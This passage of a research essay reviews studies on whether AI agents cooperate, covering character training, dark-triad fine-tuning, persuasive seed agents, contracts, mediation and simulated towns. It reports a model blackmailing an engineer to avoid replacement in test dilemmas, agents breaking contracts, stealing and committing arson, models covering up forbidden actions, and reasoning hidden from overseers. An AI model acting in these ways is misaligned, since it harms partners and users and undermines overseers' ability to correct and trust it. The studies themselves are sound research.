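But the agreeable models consistently got the worst results for themselves. Against a partner who always defects, a player who also always defects serves 30 years over ten rounds. A player who cooperates 44% of the time serves about 39, and the extra years all come from rounds in which the partner went free. This is what the earlier formula predicted for an agent with a high w. A developer that makes only its own agents agreeable may mostly help whoever is willing to exploit them.

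People who do well in repeated games tend to start by cooperating, retaliate when a partner defects, and forgive once the partner cooperates again. Steering the model towards agreeableness made it forgiving but removed most of its retaliation. The experiment used one model and one set of payoffs, so another model might retaliate more under the same steering. Still, a trait that makes an agent nicer to everyone is probably the wrong target, because a cooperative agent protects itself by treating partners differently according to how they behave.

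### Training on moral rewards

Fine-tuning allows a more precise target because the developer chooses what to reward. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, rewarding them for moral conduct. According to *MoralReason* (2025), they used several reward functions to represent different moral frameworks, including utilitarianism and deontology.

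The choice between these two rewards affects whether the agent can be exploited. A utilitarian reward adds up both players' points, which is the same as setting w to 1, so an agent that learned to maximize it perfectly would keep cooperating with a partner who always defects. A deontological reward penalizes the agent for breaking a rule, regardless of the points. If the rule is never to defect against a partner who has just cooperated, the agent can still defect against one who has just defected.

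The agents learned the strategies their rewards favored and carried the moral framework over to similar games. *MoralReason* doubts that this proves much, since the training was long and the test games resembled the one the agents had trained on. It also objects that Tennant and colleagues rewarded only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it, which makes it hard to tell why an agent behaved well.

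*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) takes another route, with no reward at all. It calculates what an ideal agent of a given type would choose in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other, and uses those choices as training examples for OpenAI's GPT-4o. One type is the purely selfish *homo economicus*. The other is *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everybody acted the same way. In its simplest form, with a moral weight κ between 0 and 1, *homo moralis* maximizes

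U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner made the same choice

Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4κ, so *homo moralis* cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. Against a partner who defects, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates if κ is at least 1/3. This principle doesn't involve caring about the partner, but it causes the same problem as a high w, because an agent with a κ high enough to cooperate with a cooperator also cooperates with a defector. Before training an agent to follow a moral theory exactly, a developer should check how an agent following it would act toward a partner who does not share it.

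### Training a dark character

Lulla and colleagues used the same method in reverse, creating dark-triad models by training them on extreme answers to personality questionnaires. They reworded some items so that half the answers were agreement and half disagreement, which kept the models from just learning to agree. The Machiavellian set had 36 items, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64, but the researchers had to leave out 20 of the psychopathic items for OpenAI's models because they broke the company's usage policies. They also trained "light" counterparts on the opposite answers. In all, they produced 56 altered models from seven base models and gave each one every test five times.

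Outside the questionnaires, the effects differed by trait. The table compares the dark versions on two kinds of moral dilemma and on a game with three chances to gain by lying.

| Version | Endorsed harm that nothing justifies | Endorsed harm for a greater good | Lies in three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Psychopathic | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |
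| Narcissistic | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| All three traits | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 |

The results behind these averages varied widely. For unjustified harm, the standard deviation was 26.5 percentage points among the Machiavellian versions and 8.5 among the unaltered models, so the same few dozen items probably changed some models a lot and others very little.

The experiment is good evidence that character matters, since a small change in how a model describes itself affected decisions about lying and harm that its training did not cover. Lulla and colleagues think that models already contain such personas and that the training only activates them. The light versions scored lower on a dark-triad questionnaire than the unaltered models, so training can push a model in either direction. This is also a risk for developers who want cooperative agents, because anyone able to fine-tune a well-behaved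 model could make it much worse with about 140 short answers. It is less clear how much worse the model would then treat a partner in a social dilemma, because Lulla and colleagues did not have their models play one.

### Exploitation without lies

Testing whether an agent lies may not reveal a bad character. In a steering experiment by Berg and Lulla, Llama-3.3-70B became more exploitative without becoming more deceptive.

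The three amplified internal features were labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". On a five-point scale, the model's willingness to claim credit for a team's work rose from 2 to 4, and its willingness to let a misunderstanding continue for its own benefit rose from 2 to 3.6. It endorsed unjustified harm in 48% of dilemmas, up from 20%. But its score stayed at 1, the most honest score, in the two deception scenarios, where it could let a colleague take the blame for something or hide a defect from a car buyer.

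Berg and Lulla suggest that developers have trained models so thoroughly not to lie that they now stay honest even after changes that weaken other restraints. If so, an agent could take credit for other agents' work, report their errors to get ahead and benefit from their mistakes without saying anything false. A lie detector would not catch this agent, so an overseer would have to look at who gains and who loses from what it does.

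The evidence that steering did not increase deception is thin, however. In the game where the model could send another player a false message, its answers were identical in every condition, even when the prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game probably would not have shown an effect of steering either. The two written deception scenarios are more informative. With the Machiavellian prompt, the model averaged 4.83 over all twelve scenarios. If both deception scores had stayed at 1, the average could not have exceeded 4.33. The scenarios can therefore register deception, and steering did not produce it.

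But there were only two scenarios, and the line between the categories is blurry. Letting a misunderstanding continue counted as exploitation, while letting a colleague take the blame counted as deception. The fine-tuned dark-triad models did lie more. Tests for lying will probably catch some sociopathic agents and miss others.

When Berg and Lulla turned the same three features down instead of up, the model endorsed unjustified harm in 40% of dilemmas, twice as often as with no steering, and scored higher on narcissism. Developers therefore can't assume that reversing an intervention that worsens a model's character will improve it.

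### Spreading cooperation through conversation

A developer can train only its own agents, but they will meet many agents that others made. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one trained agent, which it calls a seed, could persuade untrained agents to cooperate.

The study used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate (black) or defect (red). Each team gets 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three in round 5, by five in round 8 and by ten in round 10, to tempt teams into betrayal.

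The training data came from Kimi-K2, a large Chinese model that had cooperated well in earlier trials. It played 10,000 simulated games in five story settings, such as a pandemic in which countries could share vaccines. Hsing and colleagues kept the cases in which it chose to cooperate and argued from the good of everyone involved. They discarded those in which it reasoned about retaliation or only about results. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, on the remaining cases.

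In settings new to the seed, teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. The rate was 62.2% with one seed and four untrained agents, and 95.6% with five seeds. One Qwen seed also raised cooperation among agents based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from about 65% to 92%, but its effect on a Mistral model was smaller and less consistent.

Hsing and colleagues attribute the effect to persuasion. With one seed in the team, 61 votes by untrained agents changed to cooperation after the discussion and 28 changed away from it. They also ran a version in which seeds could announce their votes but not explain them.

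| Seeds in a team of five | Cooperation when seeds could argue | Cooperation when seeds could only announce votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

In the lower rows, three silent seeds got their way only half the time, even though they are a majority of five and could win every vote on their own. Taking away their arguments must have changed how the seeds themselves voted, so the comparison exaggerates how much they persuaded the others.

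Another control raises a similar doubt. When the researchers trained an agent on general reasoning problems instead of cooperative arguments, adding one such agent raised cooperation from 25% to 41%. Adding more did not help, and five of them cooperated only 31% of the time, so cooperative training clearly matters. But some of the effect of a single seed may come from adding any agent that differs from the rest. Fine-tuning is also not the only way to get a persuasive agent, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the seed when prompted to promote cooperation.

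When Hsing and colleagues replaced three seeds with untrained agents, the cooperation rate fell from 100% to 82.5% but stayed far above that of teams that had never had a seed. However, the agents could see the results of earlier rounds, so they may just have been continuing a pattern.

Seeds were much less effective where agents met in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulation where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive, two agents talk, agree on a trade and then decide whether to honor it. When 20% of the population were seeds, neutral agents dealing with each other late in the simulation completed only 9.7% of their trades, compared with 17.9% in a world without seeds. The rate rose to 55.3% when half the population were seeds. A speech to a team reaches everyone at once, but when agents met in pairs, most neutral agents had too many bad experiences with each other before they had enough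 good ones.

A persuasive agent can spread any disposition. The researchers trained another seed agent to argue for defection, and adding one to a team of Llama agents cut cooperation from 62% to 13%.

The cooperative seed may persuade its team to be exploited, because it learned from examples in which cooperation was the right answer whatever the other team did. A team that cooperates in every round against one that always defects ends with −150 points, when it would have lost only 75 by defecting too. Steering a single model towards agreeableness similarly made it exploitable. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the persuasion would hold up against agents that deceive strategically.

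### Whether trained character carries over

The main objection to relying on character is that an agent may learn to behave well only in situations like those it trained on. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the tests. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on near-copies of the tests did not make the model behave better in separate, broader audits, and it made the problem harder to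 detect.

Training the model to give good advice worked better. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model helped them think it through, so the model had nothing to gain and no action to take. This training matched the best result from the near-copies with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate was 19%.

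Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They conclude that teaching a model why conduct is right generalizes better than showing it examples of right conduct. Their conclusion is consistent with the criticism in *MoralReason* of rewarding choices alone, and it may help explain why training on arguments worked so well for Hsing and colleagues.

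The benefits survived further reinforcement learning, but that training was itself meant to make the models harmless. Byrnes worries about large amounts of reinforcement learning for other purposes, such as completing difficult tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, including deception, and the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But as Anthropic notes in its summary of the work, the researchers also did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

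Lindsey (2026), another researcher at the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often carries over badly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior in only a narrow range of situations. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

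The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues selected the methods that carried over best to new situations, after many others had failed to, and tested them mainly on older or smaller models. Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out. That judgment comes from a plan for future research and has no experiment behind it to compare with the figures in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it draws on experience with newer models. Together, the accounts suggest that good character can carry over to new situations but that developers cannot count on it. It is also getting harder to check why a model behaved well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer who reads its written reasoning may not find the explanation there.

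None of Anthropic's tests was a social dilemma. Hsing and colleagues came closest to testing whether cooperation itself carries over when they ran Sugarscape again and told every agent to be an exploiter. Agents that had trained only on the Red-Black Game completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents, and 85% of them avoided starvation, compared with 13%. Their training evidently outweighed their instructions, which is desirable when the instructions come from a swindler but less so when they come from a user who just wants a hard bargain. The agents' ratings of their own selfishness hardly changed.

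But honest trading was also the best way to stay alive in Sugarscape, so training may have made the agents better at surviving rather than more considerate. Results are worse when morality and self-interest conflict. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested leading models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context that made the selfish choice plainly wrong. The models often chose selfishly anyway, especially when acting morally would have lowered their payoff.

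## The view that cooperation depends on incentives

A developer can shape the character of its own agents but not of other developers' agents. For example, a company that runs a marketplace for AI agents cannot see how other developers trained the agents that trade there, or what users told those agents to do. Proponents of a third view therefore accept the agents as they are and try to change the situation in which the agents interact, so that even a purely selfish agent does best by cooperating.

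Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that moral training and prosocial prompts help only where developers and users choose to use them. Tewolde also doubts that an instruction to make sacrifices for others would survive strong pressure to earn more.

Agents with nearly perfect goals can still fail to cooperate. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) illustrates this with a version of the traveler's dilemma in which two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses the quality of its own part, from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 points for choosing the lower quality, or 2 points each if they choose the same. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, its partner then does better by dropping to 5, and the same reasoning takes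 both down to 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. With more quality levels, this happens even if the bonus is tiny compared with the value of good service. It would not happen if the agents cared nothing for the bonus, so the example is an argument against relying on agents' character when it is only almost good.

### Repetition and reputation

A cooperation mechanism is a rule or service that makes cooperation serve agents' interests without changing what they want. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracting.

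Repeated interaction is the most familiar incentive to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can lead even an agent indifferent to others' welfare to cooperate. This incentive is absent when agents interact only once, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of a nuclear war.

Reputation extends the idea to strangers. Agents change partners every round, but each can look up what its new partner did before. An agent that cheats still gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in every later round, but the punishment comes from its new partners instead of the agent it cheated.

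An agent's record can be hard to interpret, because an agent that defected last round may have cheated an honest partner or punished a cheat. If everyone shuns it in either case, punishing cheats hurts the punisher, and agents will stop doing it. One solution is to track each agent's standing. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing, but not by defecting against one in bad standing. Agents cooperate with those in good standing and defect against the rest. To apply this rule, an agent has to know the standing of its partner's past partners, which depends on how they treated their own partners, and so on back to the first round.

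### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. It announces in advance how it will act, which can depend on how many agents have delegated to it. Navigation apps do something similar when they route many drivers at once.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate to it and defects if only one does. The table gives an agent's own payoff, using the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0).

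| | Partner delegates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 2 points if the partner delegates too. To delegate, a selfish agent has to trust the mediator but not its partner, because the mediator never cooperates with an agent that has not delegated.

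### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose two agents agree that if only one of them defects, the defector pays the cooperator t points. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − t, so cooperating is better when t is above 2. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth t and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when t is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. With a payment of 3, the game becomes:

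| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The dilemma is gone, and if both agents cooperate, nobody pays anything.

Contracts can also restrain spiteful agents, which repetition does poorly. For an agent that gives its partner's points a weight of w, the payment has to exceed

t = (2 − 3w) / (1 − w)

for any w from −1 up to 2/3. This comes to 2 for an indifferent agent and about 2.33 for a mildly spiteful one with w = −1/2. An agent with w = −1, which cares only about the difference between the two scores, would need a payment above 2.5. Repetition could not move that agent at all if it discounted the future. But it would have no reason to sign, because it ends level with its partner with or without the contract.

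A promise is much weaker without a payment to back it. Talk changed many votes in the Red-Black Game, but in theory it should not change a purely selfish agent's choice, since defecting still gives that agent a higher payoff no matter how many promises the players make.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish agents. The result applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own, and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With any of the mechanisms in place, the game has an equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs of the better outcome. This equilibrium does not depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time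 came.

The proof uses much the same plan for each mechanism. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone departs from the plan, everyone goes back to the worse equilibrium. For contracting, each player who does their part collects a payment from every other player. The payment is larger than anything a player could gain by acting differently. If everyone does their part, the payments cancel out.

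These mechanisms work only under certain conditions. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round. Reputation also requires agents to see the full record, including the history of past partners. If they see only their partner's own history, the proof gives a weaker result, in which some threats may not be believable. Players must care only about their own points, and contracts must pay out. Every player must also gain from the better outcome, because an agent that already does as well as it can has no reason to sign a contract, delegate or cooperate.

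### How language models used the mechanisms

The four mechanisms are equal in the theorem, so any difference between them in practice comes from how agents use them. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All are weaker than today's leading models. They told each model to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1, so that it could not simply repeat what it had read about a famous game.

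The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the trust game and a four-choice version of the traveler's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers ran every combination of models three times and collected over 50,000 decisions. With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the previous three rounds. With mediation and contracting, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. A contract took effect only if everyone signed.

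The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. The overall scores come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the single-game scores put their average payoffs on the same scale.

| Mechanism | Overall | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Traveler's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
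| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Reputation (past partners' records too) | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracting did best overall, mostly because it kept working in the harder games. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracting performed similarly. With a third player, repetition fell to 0.33 and mediation to 0.47, while contracting stayed at 0.88. A player who punishes a free-rider in the public goods game also punishes the other contributor, whereas a contract can charge the free-rider alone. That may explain some of the gap, although the researchers did not test it.

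Contracting also needs only one competent designer. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, and the agents signed winning contracts even more often. Mediation scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a sound mediator was available. (When Tewolde and colleagues let better-earning models become more common, repetition, mediation and contracting all came close to full cooperation.)

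The average scores don't show which models gained. Under contracting, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Full cooperation gives a score of 1, but a model can exceed that because contracts move points from one player to another. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A mechanism can raise the total score and still leave a generous agent worse off than its partners.

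### Why reputation lagged

Reputation differs from repetition mainly in that partners change every round, and this cut the average score from 0.587 to 0.321 or less. People may react differently. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, using a different game, in which people tended to give more when the partner they helped was not the one who helped them.

Tewolde's explanation is that some mechanisms are easier to understand than others. A contract states the new payoffs outright, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With a reputation record, an agent has to work out what its partner's history means, what the partner will do next and how future partners will judge its own response. In the reputation games, 58% of the models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, more than under any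 other mechanism. Adding past partners' histories, which should in theory help, lowered the scores.

Other results fit this explanation. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history, so they were hardly using the record to reward good conduct. They also cooperated less when another round was more likely, which an agent weighing its future losses correctly would not do. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%.

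The agents also had no agreed rule for interpreting the records, such as the one about standing. A fairer test of reputation would replace the raw histories with a label showing whether each agent was in good standing. If cooperation then rose sharply, the problem would be how the records were presented, not reputation itself.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Another possible mechanism for cooperation suits AI agents better than people. Two copies of the same model, given the same problem, will probably make the same choice. An agent that knows this may reason that if it cooperates, its partner probably will too, and that mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection.

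Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, so it favors cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, and since one copy's choice does not cause the other's, it recommends defecting as usual.

Suppose two agents are both inclined to cooperate, and one considers defecting. It believes that if it defects, its partner will also defect with probability b and otherwise cooperate. Its expected payoff from defecting is b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5, or 5 − 4b, compared with 3 from cooperating. The agent stays cooperative if b is at least 1/2. This is the same calculation as for *homo moralis*, except that b is a belief about the partner rather than a moral weight.

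*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reason this way. Before a single prisoner's dilemma, the researchers told nine models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o chose roughly at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%. When the researchers raised the benefit of a partner's cooperation, several models began to cooperate at much lower similarity, as the theory predicts. The models reasoned mostly about their own score and seldom about the common good.

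However, the source of the score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and, as a control, sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to the meaningful ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified the random scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

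Models also overrated their similarity to others. Their answers to a set of very hard exam questions differed so much that the models almost always defected when similarity scores were based on actual agreement. When the models instead judged similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores and cooperated more. A sociopathic agent could exploit this by presenting a high similarity score and then defecting.

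Kundu and colleagues rank similarity among the top three mechanisms because similarity scores based on moral or personality tests recovered about 72% of the possible gain. But they measured this only in the prisoner's dilemma and compared it with CoopEval's averages over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracting all scored higher, at 0.77 or more. Both comparisons are rough because the two studies used different models, but the one within the prisoner's dilemma does not support ranking similarity in the top three.

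Agents that could read each other's code would have better grounds for trust. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and neither can gain by submitting a different one, but even a trivial difference in the code stops them from cooperating. A more robust program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulations happens to cooperate unconditionally and the rest copy it. This works for short programs, but nobody can read a large language model's code and tell what it will do.

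### Whether agents will choose the good equilibrium

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the agents may not reach it. Defecting every time and refusing every contract is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If one agent refuses to sign a contract, for instance, the other's signature makes no difference.

This objection is weakest against contracts. Signing the contract above never leaves a selfish agent worse off and gains it 2 points if its partner signs too. Once both have signed, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. Repetition can go wrong in far more ways, because patient players can sustain an enormous range of outcomes, good and bad, and have to settle on one. Cooperation can also collapse suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As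 conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation went straight from everyone to no one.

### Enforcement and hidden breaches

In CoopEval, the software carried out every contract automatically and could monitor every action, but agents outside a laboratory can often sign a contract and then break it.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models break contracts. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol each played the customer or supplier in eleven-week catering contracts, with instructions to maximize their own payoff. Their partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as they did. The models broke the contract first in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and the role. GPT-5.6-Sol did so most often, in 90% of its games as a customer, typically by withholding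 the last payment once all the food had arrived. The argument about a known final round predicts this, since the supplier has nothing left to withhold after the last delivery.

The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'.

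Defenders of contracts can answer that software can enforce some agreements by itself. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board of colored tiles, paying a chip of the matching color for each step. Each player had mostly one color of chip, so on many boards they needed each other's help. Without a contract, a player could promise to pay for some of its partner's steps, but the models failed to keep 32% of these promises on average. When the players could agree on a contract that transferred the chips automatically, their joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

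The wording of the contract also mattered. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with automatic contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with contracts in ordinary language, which a separate model interpreted at each step. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many tiles as the automatic ones, but players who had one tended to assume it was enough and made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. On boards where one player could finish alone, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, so a selfish agent in the stronger position would have had little reason to sign.

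Automatic enforcement works only for actions that the software can observe. A program can check whether a chip or a payment has arrived, but it can't as easily check whether code is well made. If an agent has to pay only when someone notices its breach, with probability p, the payment in the prisoner's dilemma has to exceed 2/p to deter a breach. At a 5% chance of detection, the agent would have to pay more than 40 points for a breach that gains it 2. Few agents could put up that much. Wyse and colleagues also point out that anyone can create and delete AI agents at will, which makes it hard to hold an agent to its debts or its reputation.

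Mechanisms can support each other, however. When Sajja and colleagues told the models either that they would deal with the same partner again or that they must not breach first, the rate of unprovoked breaches fell to 2.8–13.1%. Both interventions were only text in a prompt, so whoever controls the prompt could omit them, and the models earned less when they complied. To get the same effect from strangers' agents, a platform would have to ensure that they actually deal with the same partners again.

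### How far the rankings carry over

Tewolde concedes that *CoopEval* compared particular versions of each mechanism. Contracting and mediation may owe some of their success to the voting procedure, and a different form of reputation might do much better. The ranking may also change when some agents are trying to wreck the system. *CoopEval* had no such agents, but *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tested several mechanisms under increasing attack in a simulated market and found mediation the most effective, with 29% more total value than communication alone. The most damaging attack combined tempting false offers with divisive messages that nobody could disprove. It cut the value by 13.3%, but the market recovered after each disruption.

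Costs could also change the ranking. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons of mechanisms mostly ignore the financial costs the mechanisms impose. In CoopEval, agents could write, sign and enforce a contract for free. A real contract may require a deposit, which an agent can't use to pay anyone else. For a small trade between agents that will never meet again, the cheapest adequate option may be to have no contract, which leaves the outcome to the agents' characters.

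## The view that behaviour depends on the group

Where no contract is worth making, the outcome depends on the agents' characters. According to a fourth view, however, an agent's behaviour depends partly on the group it is in. In the strongest version of this view, no model is cooperative or sociopathic regardless of its group. A model that deals honestly with honest partners may cheat when its partners cheat, and one that looks vicious in one group may be harmless in another.

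The group could plausibly affect an agent's behaviour through the text the agent reads. A language model's weights do not change while it works, but that text does, and in a group other agents write much of it. An agent that has spent a week among agents that steal has many thefts in its memory when it decides what to do next. Its neighbours' conduct also changes which actions benefit it, as in the GovSim fishery. Some results already described fit the group view. Hsing and colleagues' trained agent changed how its teammates voted, and Cassel and colleagues found that a model's apparent concern for another agent depended on which agent it was. However, those encounters were short, and the group view is mainly about agents that live together for a long time.

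### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools, and ran ten language-model agents in it for 15 days. They compared five such worlds. A different model ran all ten agents in each of four worlds, and the fifth mixed the four models. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every world.

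Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more at regular sessions where agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also ask each other for credits, or steal them. At the town hall, agents propose laws, which need 70% support to pass. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the agents have tools for all three.

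Crimes in the table are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. The totals come from Desmarais's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, and the proposal counts for the last three worlds come from Gizmodo.

| World | Survivors | Crimes | Proposals and votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals; 98% of 332 votes in favor | 32 |
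| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | over 680 | 55–85% of votes in favor | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within 4 days) | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% passed | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected | 15 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public claims must be testable. In the Grok world, one agent punched another within hours, the victim punched back, and threats and a theft soon followed. The Gemini agents talked a great deal and built elaborate shared stories with no basis in the state of the town, and their crimes kept rising until the end.

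The researchers changed only the model across these four worlds, so the results are better evidence that the model matters than that the group does. The evidence for the group view comes from the fifth world.

### Kade and normative drift

The mixed world had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. One of the Claude agents, Kade, was a risk researcher. In the all-Claude world, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent, Flora, began setting fire to buildings, and burned both Kade's home and the public library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. Those were Kade's only three violations in 4,122 actions.

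Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct shifts towards the norms of the agents around it. They argue that the drift can go in both directions, and they compare how often each model's agents broke a rule in the two settings.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
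| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Kade's change is too small to prove much. Kade acted more than twice as often in the mixed world, so even if it had been equally prone to breaking rules in both worlds, there was about a one-in-three chance that all three violations would fall in the mixed one. Coincidence is less likely if the comparison includes the other Claude agents, but the three acts were part of one quarrel and are closer to a single event. One of them was a threat, which is not a crime under the definition used for the totals above.

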